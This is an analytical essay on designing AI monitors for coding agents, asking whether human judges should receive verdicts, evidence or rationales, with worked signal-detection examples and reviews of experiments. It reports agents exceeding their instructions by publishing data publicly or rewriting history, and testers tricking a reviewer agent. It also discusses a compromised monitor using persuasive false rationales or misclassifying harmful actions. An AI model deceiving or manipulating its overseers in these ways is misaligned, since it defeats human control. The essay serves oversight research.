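# Whether AI monitors should give human decision-makers explanations or only verdicts

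## The monitor, the human judge and what passes between them

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by itself through actions such as reading files, running commands and sending data across a network. Some of these actions do damage, and there are too many for people to watch them all, so developers have begun to use monitors, which are AI systems that examine another AI system's output or actions and report on them. A person, called the judge, may still make the final decision after receiving the report. The designers must decide whether the monitor gives the judge only its conclusion or its reasons as well.

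Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly build fails. The agent collects a log file and requests permission to upload it to a public file-sharing site, where a colleague could open it. The monitor flags the request, and the engineer, as the judge, must approve or refuse it. This case is fictional, but similar ones have occurred. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent that set out to share a script for debugging and composed a command to post it on GitHub's snippet service. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

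The engineer can always read the request itself, with the command, the file name and the destination. What the monitor adds to it can grow step by step:

| The monitor passes on | What the engineer reads besides the request |
|---|---|
| A flag | "Flagged." |
| A score | "Risk: 87 out of 100." |
| Evidence | Line 212 of the log, word for word: a setting named DB_PASSWORD and its value. The engineer's own instruction, word for word: "Find out why the nightly build fails." |
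| A rationale | "The log contains a live database password. The user asked for a diagnosis and never authorised publication. Anyone could read the file at this address, so the upload should not go ahead." |
| Everything | The flag, the score, both quotations and the paragraph of argument |

The flag and the score are both verdicts. A verdict is the monitor's conclusion, given as a word such as "flag" or "clear" or as a number on a fixed scale. In a verdict-only design, the judge receives nothing else from the monitor. The two quotations are evidence, which is material the judge can check apart from the monitor's argument. The monitor's written argument is its rationale. In an evidence-only design, the judge receives evidence the monitor selected, but not its verdict or rationale.

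Suppose the password on line 212 is an expired test value and the upload would harm no one. An engineer who has only the flag doesn't know what to look for and must read the whole log or guess. With the quotation, the engineer can look up the value and find that it has expired. With only the rationale, the engineer has just the monitor's word that the password is live, which is wrong, but can at least see that the objection depends on the password. Even this requires the rationale to be faithful, meaning that it states the considerations that produced the verdict. A monitor could flag the upload because the web address was unfamiliar and then write a fluent paragraph about passwords, and the engineer couldn't tell from the paragraph that this had happened.

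### What two developers pass on

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a separate model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run. The classifier blocks actions without asking the user, who can step in afterwards. The user sees a notice with the matched rule in brackets, as in this example from Anthropic's configuration guide: "bash denied by auto mode · [Data Exfiltration] · /permissions". To read the blocked command, the user opens a list of recent denials or finds the call in the conversation. From the list, the user can also mark the action for another try. The agent gets a reason too, which in most sessions names the rule "rather than giving a written explanation", according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

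The user sees a flag with its category and can view the raw action in one more step. According to Anthropic's engineers, the classifier has a fast first stage that outputs only yes or no and a second stage that reasons at length in writing about whatever the first stage flagged, but the notice leaves that reasoning out.

OpenAI made a different choice for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval to reach beyond it. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent that decides on these approvals in place of the user. It sends the main agent a rationale, with an instruction not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex finds an acceptable way forward after more than half of the reviewer's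 denials. In their illustrative snapshot of internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer denied 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

A Codex user can overrule a denial by picking it from a list, which permits one retry. OpenAI does not specify whether that list shows the rationale. *Codex CLI Guardian Approval* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's blog post and so a weaker source, reports that Codex passes the reviewer's risk level, decision and "human-readable rationale" to the protocol it uses to notify other programs, which could presumably show them to a person. In both products, then, the monitor's explanation is mainly for the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, the human sees something close to a bare verdict.

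### Hits, false alarms and where the line falls

Comparing designs requires a way to score both the monitor and the judge, and a single accuracy figure is not enough. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers detect faint signals, starts from the hit rate, which is the share of harmful cases that the observer rejects, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the observer rejects.

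The following numbers are illustrative. An agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15.4%, are correct, so on average more than five out of six flags that the judge receives concern harmless actions.

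That share is not fanciful. Anthropic's engineers tested their classifier on real traffic and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, those rates would yield about 8 correct blocks and 40 mistaken ones per 10,000 actions, so roughly 17% of blocks would be correct. (The one in 1,000 is an assumption, and 52 cases is a small basis for a miss rate.)

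Two quantities lie behind any pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Sensitivity is how well the observer tells harmful cases from harmless ones. The criterion is how much suspicion the observer requires before rejecting a case. The usual formulas are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A larger $d'$ means better discrimination. A lower $c$ means a readier hand with rejections. The monitor in the example has a $d'$ of about 2.93 and a $c$ of about 0.18.

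The monitor's owner could raise the threshold for flagging an action. If this lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% with sensitivity unchanged, the hit rate would drop to about 73%. The monitor would raise 172 flags, 42% of them correct, but it would miss 27 harmful actions instead of 10. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% while keeping all 90 hits would require greater sensitivity.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five language models checked restaurant recommendations, half of them correct and half with one planted error. The experiment varied how detailed an account of its own checking came with each recommendation, but the evidence that exposed the error was always visible. With no account, the models rejected 99% of the flawed recommendations and 39% of the correct ones. With the most elaborate account, they rejected all the flawed ones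 and 60% of the correct ones. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 because the models became more suspicious of every recommendation (the criterion went from −0.94 to −1.58), while their sensitivity barely changed ($d'$ went from 2.42 to 2.68). By the paper's own calculation, a detailed account does more good than harm only if a missed error is more than about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody tested the same items on people, so the result doesn't show whether explanations would make a human judge more or less suspicious.

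### Following the monitor too much or too little

Suppose that cleared actions run at once and the 585 flagged ones go to a judge. Refusing all of them would stop 90 harmful actions and 495 harmless ones, while approving all of them would make the monitor useless. The monitor's report is useful if it helps the judge refuse the 90 and approve the 495. A report that only makes the judge refuse more or less often shifts the judge's criterion without helping the judge tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

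In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the goal as appropriate reliance, which means that the person intervenes when the AI system errs and trusts it when it works well. Over-reliance is following the monitor when it is wrong and the judge alone would have done better. The engineer over-relies if they would have recognised the expired password but refuse the upload because of the flag. A judge also over-relies by allowing a harmful action because the monitor mistakenly cleared it. Under-reliance is failing to follow the monitor when it is right, as when the engineer has dismissed so many false alarms that they dismiss a genuine leak too.

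The definition of over-reliance compares the judge with the same judge unaided, who may perform poorly. For a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so if they had deferred to it whenever it cleared a command, they would have approved only 6 more dangerous commands.

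Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers were not guarding their own code. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they refused harmless prompts. Without that rate, we can't tell how much of the 13.6% result reflects difficulty telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and how much reflects a general readiness to approve, and these problems need different remedies. But refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks more like habit than ignorance of what the commands do.

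### The case for reasons and the case against

People who want the judge to see reasons can cite the 585 flags. A judge who gets only a flag knows that it is probably wrong, but has nothing specific to this action to help decide whether it is. A rationale shows the judge where to look and may draw on material the judge has no time to read. Gaube and colleagues say that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed, and they list explainability among the possible prerequisites for effective oversight.

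Reasons also let auditors trace an error to its source afterwards. When Anthropic's engineers examined the dangerous actions that their classifier had allowed, they found that it had identified the danger in most cases but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The engineers could hardly have learned this from a log of bare "allow" verdicts. Audits therefore require the monitor's reasons to be recorded, but that does not by itself require the judge to read those reasons before deciding.

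The opposing worry is that an explanation can persuade the reader even when its conclusion is false. Explanations tend to raise agreement with the monitor, and a more capable monitor can presumably argue better for a wrong verdict. The danger is greater with a compromised monitor, whose training, an attacker, or text planted in its input has led it to report with some aim other than accuracy. Trębacz and colleagues report such manipulation at OpenAI, where testers found ways to mislead the Auto-review agent into approving commands. A monitor that gives only a verdict can still lie, but it has much less opportunity to be convincing, and some designs restrict a monitor's output for that reason.

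Anthropic already acts on this worry between the agent and the monitor. Its engineers remove the agent's prose from what the classifier reads "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". When they left in both the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse on their test set of overstepping agents. Because the test added both kinds of text at once, it doesn't show that the agent's arguments alone made the classifier worse. It shows even less about how a person would respond, since the classifier is a model.

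Much of the disagreement depends on what the judge can check. If the engineer can look up the password in a minute, a rationale that points to it does little harm even when a hostile monitor wrote it, because the lookup will expose a false claim, though not a relevant fact that the monitor left out. If the decisive fact is in a system that the engineer cannot open, the monitor's argument replaces the engineer's judgement. Withholding the argument does not restore that judgement, because the engineer still cannot open the system and has only a flag that is wrong more than five times out of six.

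## What an explanation can add to the judge's decision

One way to value an explanation is to measure how much better the judge decides with it than without it. This requires weighting each kind of mistake by how bad it is. Suppose letting a harmful action through has a weight of 10 and blocking a harmless one has a weight of 1. These weights are illustrative, like the 10,000 actions in the earlier example.

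Without a monitor, the policy with the smallest loss is to allow everything, which gives a loss of 1,000 because 100 of the actions are harmful. (Blocking everything would give a loss of 9,900.) A judge who has only the monitor's flags can't tell one flagged action from another and must treat all 585 alike. Allowing them would give a loss of 900 and blocking them gives a loss of 495, so the judge blocks them. The 10 harmful actions that the monitor cleared add another 100, for a total loss of 595.

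Now suppose that each flag comes with a rationale. Some rationales describe a specific danger, such as a live password in a file bound for a public site, while the rest mention only something vague, such as an unfamiliar web address.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful | Cost of blocking | Cost of allowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rationale | 80 | 45 | 64% | 45 | 800 |
| Weak rationale | 10 | 450 | 2.2% | 450 | 100 |

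The judge blocks the strong group and releases the weak one. The total cost falls to 245, made up of 45 for wrongful blocks, 100 for the harmful actions in the weak group and 100 for the harmful ones the monitor cleared. The judge also discriminates better, with $d'$ rising from 2.93 to about 3.45. The hit rate over all actions drops from 90% to 80%, but the false-alarm rate drops from 5% to under 0.5%.

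The rationales reduce the total loss by 350 only because they change what the judge does. Given the losses assumed here, blocking is the better choice whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the strong group had held 50 harmful and 145 harmless actions and the weak group 40 and 350, the risks would have been 26% and 10%. The judge would have known more about each flag but would still have blocked everything, and the total loss would have stayed at 595. The reduction also depends on an honest monitor, since a compromised one could sort harmful actions into the weak group.

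### What a signal is worth to an ideal judge

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put this kind of calculation in general form. Their decision problem consists of a state that the judge doesn't know (harmful or harmless), a set of actions (block or allow), a utility $u(a,s)$ for each combination of action and state, and the probabilities that link states to signals. A signal is anything the judge can observe before deciding. The yardstick is an ideal judge who knows all these probabilities, updates on the signal by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility. With a signal $V$, this judge achieves on average

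$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(a,s) \mid V=v\,]\Big],$$

and with no signal

$$R_\varnothing = \max_a\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(a,s)\,].$$

The value of the information in $V$ is $R_V - R_\varnothing$. Nobody who sees only $V$ can do better than $R_V$ on average. In the example, utility is negative cost, so $R_\varnothing$ is −1,000 for the 10,000 actions. The flags alone are worth 405, and the flags with rationales are worth 755.

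The central result of the framework, Proposition 1, concerns a judge who has the same material as the monitor. Let $X$ be the case, including everything the monitor read, $\hat{Y}$ the verdict and $Z$ the explanation. If $Z$ is a function of $X$ and $\hat{Y}$ alone, then

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}.$$

The explanation adds nothing for the ideal judge. Someone who knows the case and the verdict could in principle work out the explanation from them, so reading it doesn't change the odds of harm: $p(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = p(s \mid x, \hat{y})$. The judge therefore makes the same decision. Guo and colleagues prove this using the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that processing a signal can never make it more informative. The result still holds if a language model randomly produces different rationales for the same case, because the randomness is unrelated to whether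 the action is harmful.

By the same argument, a judge who has everything the monitor read and can make perfect use of it doesn't need the verdict either. The proposition implies that a monitor's verdict or rationale helps only when the judge lacks something the monitor read or can't make perfect use of it, so it doesn't support a verdict-only design.

### Where a real judge falls short of the ideal

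Often the judge hasn't seen what the monitor saw. The engineer has the upload request, while the monitor has read the whole log and the conversation before it. The proposition doesn't apply here because $X$ includes material the engineer doesn't have, so a sentence about line 212 can tell the engineer something new.

The judge may also have the material but be unable to use it. Guo and colleagues describe a misinformed agent, who takes in only a blurred version of the case, and a misoptimizing agent, who holds the right beliefs but chooses erratically for lack of time or computing power. Highlighting the relevant part of the case can help the misinformed agent form better beliefs and help the misoptimizing agent judge whether the prediction is right. Guo and colleagues also describe an uninformed agent, who knows nothing about how cases, verdicts and outcomes are related. This agent has no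 basis for assessing an argument, so an explanation helps only if it directly states something about the outcome, such as the probability that the verdict is correct.

Time is the easiest of these limits to quantify. Suppose that a careful reading of a flagged case always shows whether the action is harmful, that each reading takes the judge some effort, and that the rationale takes no time to read. The judge can then block, allow or read each case, choosing the option with the lowest expected loss, where effort counts as part of the loss.

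| Cost of reading one case | Best total without rationales | Best total with rationales | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 158.5 | 158.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 275.5 | 237.5 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 392.5 | 245 | 147.5 |
| 1 | 595 | 245 | 350 |

At 0.1 the judge reads all 585 cases in either design, and the rationales make no difference. At 0.3 they let the judge read only the strong group and release the weak one. At 0.5 a judge with rationales does best to read nothing, while a judge without them would still read every case. At 1, reading is no longer worthwhile even for a judge with bare flags, who therefore blocks everything. A judge with bare flags also blocks everything when the material cannot be opened at all. In this example the rationales help most when the judge is least able to check them, which is also when a false rationale could do the most harm.

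### From possible gain to actual gain

An explanation could be useful to an ideal judge without helping the people who receive it. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish three values. The theoretic value, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, is how much an ideal judge gains from seeing the full case. It doesn't depend on the explanation, and it shows whether the decision leaves any room for improvement. The human-complementary value, $R_X - R_{A^H}$, is the part of that gain that remains after an ideal judge has learned all it can from $A^H$, the decisions people make without the explanation. The behavioral value, $B - B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$, is the difference between people's average results with and without the explanation. Experimenters can measure it by assigning explanations at random.

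For the 585 flagged actions, the theoretic value is 495, because blocking them all gives a loss of 495 and a perfect reader would make no mistakes. Suppose that engineers can see from the request alone that 200 of the harmless actions are safe, and release them. The human-complementary value is then 295. If those 200 all belong to the weak group, the rationales can reduce the loss by only 150 instead of 350, because they largely repeat what the engineers had already noticed. If the engineers, out of caution, still block half of the remaining weak group, the behavioral value is 75. A designer who measured only this 75 might conclude that the rationales were poor, although they would have reduced the loss by twice as much if the engineers had released the whole weak group.

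Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments in which a model advised people. In one of them, Lai and Tan asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing two similar reviews raised it by 8. Participants had a lot of room to improve, since their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the value an ideal judge could have extracted from the reviews.

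But highlighting words at random also raised accuracy by 0.07, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.10 that overlaps the others. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is genuine. They may have made people read more closely or follow the model more readily, and the reanalysis doesn't separate these possibilities. Either way, most of the gain from the real highlights may have depended little on which words they marked.

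In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation, including some by human experts, changed accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.01. Most of them contained almost no information that the participants' own decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues argue that a pilot study without explanations would have predicted the failure, though they made this argument when the results were already known.

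They also tried a task closer to AI oversight. They trained one model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, and the judge had to say which of the two had produced a given text. The explanations listed features found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into patterns that people can describe in words. Listing one or two features didn't improve the judge's accuracy. Three features improved it by 0.02, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04. An ideal judge would have got nearly all of its improvement from the first three.

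In this audit, the human judge was replaced by a language model, Qwen3-14B, the same model that had written the descriptions of the features. Its instructions also differed between conditions, because only the version with features told it to act as a security analyst. That instruction probably had little effect by itself, since accuracy didn't change when the model was given a single feature. The result shows that one model used more of the explanations as they grew longer, but not whether an engineer would.

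### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. These gave 370 effect sizes, which Guo and colleagues mistakenly call 370 studies. Each effect size is a difference in performance measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations.

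The relative skill of the human and the AI mattered much more. When the human was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. On fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. This may be because people who know a task well also know better when to overrule the advice. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. If they are typical of human judges, approving an agent's commands seems more like judging the hotel reviews than the birds.

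*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis of experiments with generative AI, seems to contradict the earlier finding on explanations. It used AI agents to find and code 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and explanations were associated with larger gains for people using AI over people working alone (p = 0.002). People and AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone, by an effect size of 0.35.

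This is weaker support for explanations than it looks. The comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants, and it is presented as exploratory, with no correction for the number of factors tested. The gain over people alone would also be larger if explanations merely led people to follow an AI that was better than they were. For a monitor, that would be a reason to let the monitor decide, and it would still be unclear whether explanations help anyone catch the monitor's mistakes.

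### Whether the judge must be able to check

Fok and Weld (2023) offer a reason for these mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a route to the exit exists, a person must trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is quicker than finding a route.

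Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed such a check and whether the human and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 results, the explanation allowed no check and the pair did not do better. In 5, the explanation allowed a check and the pair did better. In the other 3, there was no check, and the pair did better even without explanations. All 29 results fit the theory, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations were checkable, and the outcomes were already known.

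They name two ways in which an explanation that describes only the AI's reasoning can fail. The answer may be wrong for a plausible reason, as when the monitor objects to a password that has expired. Or the answer may be right for a wrong reason, as when the monitor cites the expired password but the log also contains customers' addresses. The engineer then finds that the password has expired and releases the upload. On this view, it matters less whether the rationale is faithful, at least for a single decision, because an engineer can look up line 212 whether or not that line produced the verdict.

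Checks of this kind can be one-sided. A drawn route that crosses a wall is invalid, but another route may exist. Similarly, one quoted line can show that a log contains a password, but no single line can show that the log contains nothing harmful. Checking an explanation should therefore help a judge more when the monitor flags a log than when it clears one.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested when people check an AI's answers. Their five studies, with 731 participants, used mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilots. They counted any acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance, whether or not the person would have done better alone. In the first study, drawing the AI's route reduced over-reliance in the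 largest mazes but made no difference in small or medium ones. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too.

In later studies, people over-relied on the AI less when its explanation was easier to check (a line drawn on the maze rather than written directions such as "left, up, right") and when a correct answer paid more. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and that many earlier explanations failed because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. In these mazes, though, the AI's route visibly crossed a wall whenever it was wrong, so anyone who looked carefully would find the error. Errors in a monitor's rationale, such as a false sentence about a password, usually have no such visible sign.

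Guo and colleagues dispute that an explanation must be verifiable to be useful. They argue that this is true only where the explanation directly reveals the answer, and that it leaves out the statistical relations between explanations, predictions and cases. Even a plain summary of the model's accuracy can help, for instance by warning people to rely on their own knowledge. The priced example supports this view. A judge who releases the weak group saves 350 without verifying any case, just by knowing that only about 2% of such flags concern harmful actions.

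Part of the disagreement comes from different standards. Fok and Weld ask whether the human and the AI together do better than either alone, while Guo and colleagues count any improvement in the human's decisions. In the hotel-review experiment, the highlights improved people's accuracy, which meets Guo and colleagues' standard, but Fok and Weld still list the result as a failure. Guo and colleagues' argument here is also theoretical, with no experiment that varies how easily people can check.

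A judge who verifies the explanation needs access to the material, but can catch an error the first time it occurs. Going by the pattern instead requires a track record and a monitor that still behaves as it did when that record was made.

People learn how reliable an AI is by finding out how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis had given participants this feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate rests on 24 effect sizes. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them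 could explain the result. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn how reliable the AI is. An engineer who blocks an upload seldom finds out whether it would have done any harm, so a judge of an agent's actions would probably have to learn how reliable the AI is from test cases with known answers.

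## How verdicts and rationales pull the judge toward agreement

An engineer who has no record of the monitor's past mistakes still has to decide what to do about its flag, and experiments suggest that the flag alone will sway the decision. Psychologists call this anchoring. People who see an answer before working out their own tend to end up closer to it than they otherwise would. A rationale adds persuasion by giving arguments for the answer. Experimenters measure the verdict's effect by comparing people who work alone with people who see the verdict, and the rationale's added effect by comparing people who see only the verdict with people who also read the rationale.

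Moving toward the monitor can be reasonable, because a sensible judge would agree more often with a monitor that is usually right, even without any anchoring. The extra agreement does harm when the verdict is wrong, so those are the cases to examine.

### Seeing the answer first

An engineer who sees "Flagged" before reading the upload request will probably read it looking for problems, when they might otherwise have noticed that the log comes from a test machine.

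Valerio Capraro and colleagues tested how strongly wrong AI answers influence people. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes how they asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and picked questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. People working alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with access to the model answered 9.2% correctly. In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6%. People also became less willing to decline when the advice appeared unasked, as a monitor's flag does for a judge. Small financial stakes made them more cautious but did not remove the effect.

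The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and its questions were chosen to make the model fail, so it doesn't show how often AI advice harms people in ordinary use. The disappearance of "I don't know" answers is still a concern for oversight, because an engineer who is unsure about an upload can ask a colleague but has no reason to once the monitor has made them feel certain.

Lack of time makes the pull stronger. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave about 1,300 people logic puzzles and a chatbot set up to give some wrong answers. According to *Lidé kapitulují před AI* ("People are capitulating to AI"), from the Czech broadcaster ČT24, participants consulted the chatbot about half the time. They accepted 93% of its correct advice and more than 70% of its wrong advice, and they relied on it most under a tight time limit. Chatbots often include some reasoning with an answer,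 so these experiments show the pull of AI advice in general, and the pull of a bare verdict may be weaker.

### What a written argument adds

A rationale often fails to weaken the anchor, even though it gives the judge something to disagree with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) offer a reason based on dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions by quick rules of thumb and only some by slow analysis. A person who doesn't work through an explanation may still take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

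Reading an explanation can also take attention away from checking the evidence. In an eye-tracking study of staff rostering, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew participants' eyes away from the shift plan they were deciding on. Participants liked the explanations, and some said they felt readier to act on the advice. But they did not accept significantly more of it, even though they looked less at the plan, and their confidence in their decisions did not change significantly either.

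People also tend to take coherence as a sign of truth, although a language model can write a coherent case for almost any conclusion. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) shows how confidence can grow without accuracy. In its experiment, two language models stood in for human readers and predicted another model's output. Without help, they were right 35.8% of the time, and their average confidence was 3.33. Technical data about the prediction raised these figures to 41.7% and 3.81. Adding a written narrative to the data raised confidence again, to 3.92, but accuracy fell to 39.2%. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

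Questioning the monitor may not protect a judge from a plausible but wrong first answer. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at BCG challenged a language model's suggestions on a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the more strongly its replies supported its original answer, even when that answer was wrong.

### The MIT Solve experiment

The most direct comparison of a bare verdict with a verdict plus a rationale comes from a field experiment by Jacqueline Lane, Léonard Boussioux and colleagues. They worked with MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs competitions for social entrepreneurs, and randomly selected 48 of the 531 entries to a 2024 challenge on health equity. The 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 students) made 3,002 decisions about which entries should go on to the next round.

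*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, the first version of the study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes an experiment in which entries had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's staff regarded three as objective, such as whether a prototype existed, and two as subjective, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended a pass or a fail on each criterion. Evaluators worked without AI, with the recommendations alone, or with the recommendations and a rationale of around 200 words. Each evaluator took part in two of these three conditions. They could always read the full entry, while a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

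The table shows how often their decisions matched GPT-4's. The "No AI" column gives their agreement with recommendations that they never saw.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejecting | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

The bare recommendation raised agreement with GPT-4 by 19 percentage points, and adding a narrative raised it by only 2 more. The narrative made no difference when GPT-4 favoured an entry and added about 5 points when GPT-4 was against it. Its effect was concentrated in the subjective criteria, where evaluators followed recommendations with a narrative 12 points more often than bare ones. There was no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts were as susceptible as students.

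Later versions report the main effect inconsistently. The conference abstract of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluators with AI as "19% more likely" to side with it. The working-paper abstract, as reproduced by the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2025), gives the increase as 19 percentage points. Percentage points must be right, because a 19% relative increase would have raised agreement from 54% to only about 64%.

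GPT-4's strictness also made the evaluators stricter. The researchers let an entry through only if GPT-4 scored it at least 75% on every criterion, because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. Under this threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, GPT-4 rejected 28 of the 48 entries. Evaluators who saw its recommendations became 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Changing a monitor's threshold for flagging may therefore also change how suspicious the human judge is.

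Narratives did not improve decisions beyond bare recommendations in either version of the study, so more agreement did not mean better decisions. In the 2025 version, evaluators did better with either form of AI help than without it, whereas *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the 2026 version only bare recommendations improved decisions. Narratives led evaluators to turn down substantially more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. They also suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person recognises a wrong recommendation and ignores it. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a vendor's blog post and so a weaker source, adds that the panel had four members. Neither account gives the size of these effects.

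The time limit may explain part of this. Five 200-word rationales would take most people about four minutes to read, and the evaluators had two and a half minutes for the rationales and the entry together. They spent about the same time on an entry in all three conditions, so any time spent on the narratives left less for reading the entry or thinking about it. The mouse-tracking data fit this explanation. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a narrative. This is only a correlation, as Lane and colleagues recognise. People who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their view.

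The set-up also gave the narratives little chance to help. Evaluators could read the whole entry, so the only new information a narrative could draw on was the past decisions GPT-4 had received as examples. Otherwise it could only save them effort. An engineer who hasn't read the log stands to gain more from an explanation. There was also no fact about whether an entry was good beyond a panel's opinion, as there is about whether a password has expired.

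Even uncritical agreement can help if missing a harmful action is much worse than blocking a harmless one. In the earlier example, 90 of the 585 flags are correct, and a missed harmful action counts ten times as much as a wrongful block. Suppose rationales led the judge to block an additional 5% of the flagged actions, whether or not the flags were right. The judge would stop about 4.5 more harmful actions, which count as much as 45 wrongful blocks, and would wrongly block about 25 more harmless ones. If both mistakes counted equally, the same change would do more harm than good. In either case, the designer could get the same result by asking judges to block more.

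### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) in the medical journal *JAMA*, tested the common hope that explanations would at least expose a model that goes wrong for a bad reason. In the trial, 457 hospital clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly. A sound AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The explanations thus recovered about 2 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could well be zero.

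These explanations were heat maps laid over chest X-rays. They showed which parts of the image influenced the model but contained no argument, so they were closer to evidence than to a rationale. The clinicians could have seen from them that the biased model was relying on something irrelevant, but most of the damage from its bias remained.

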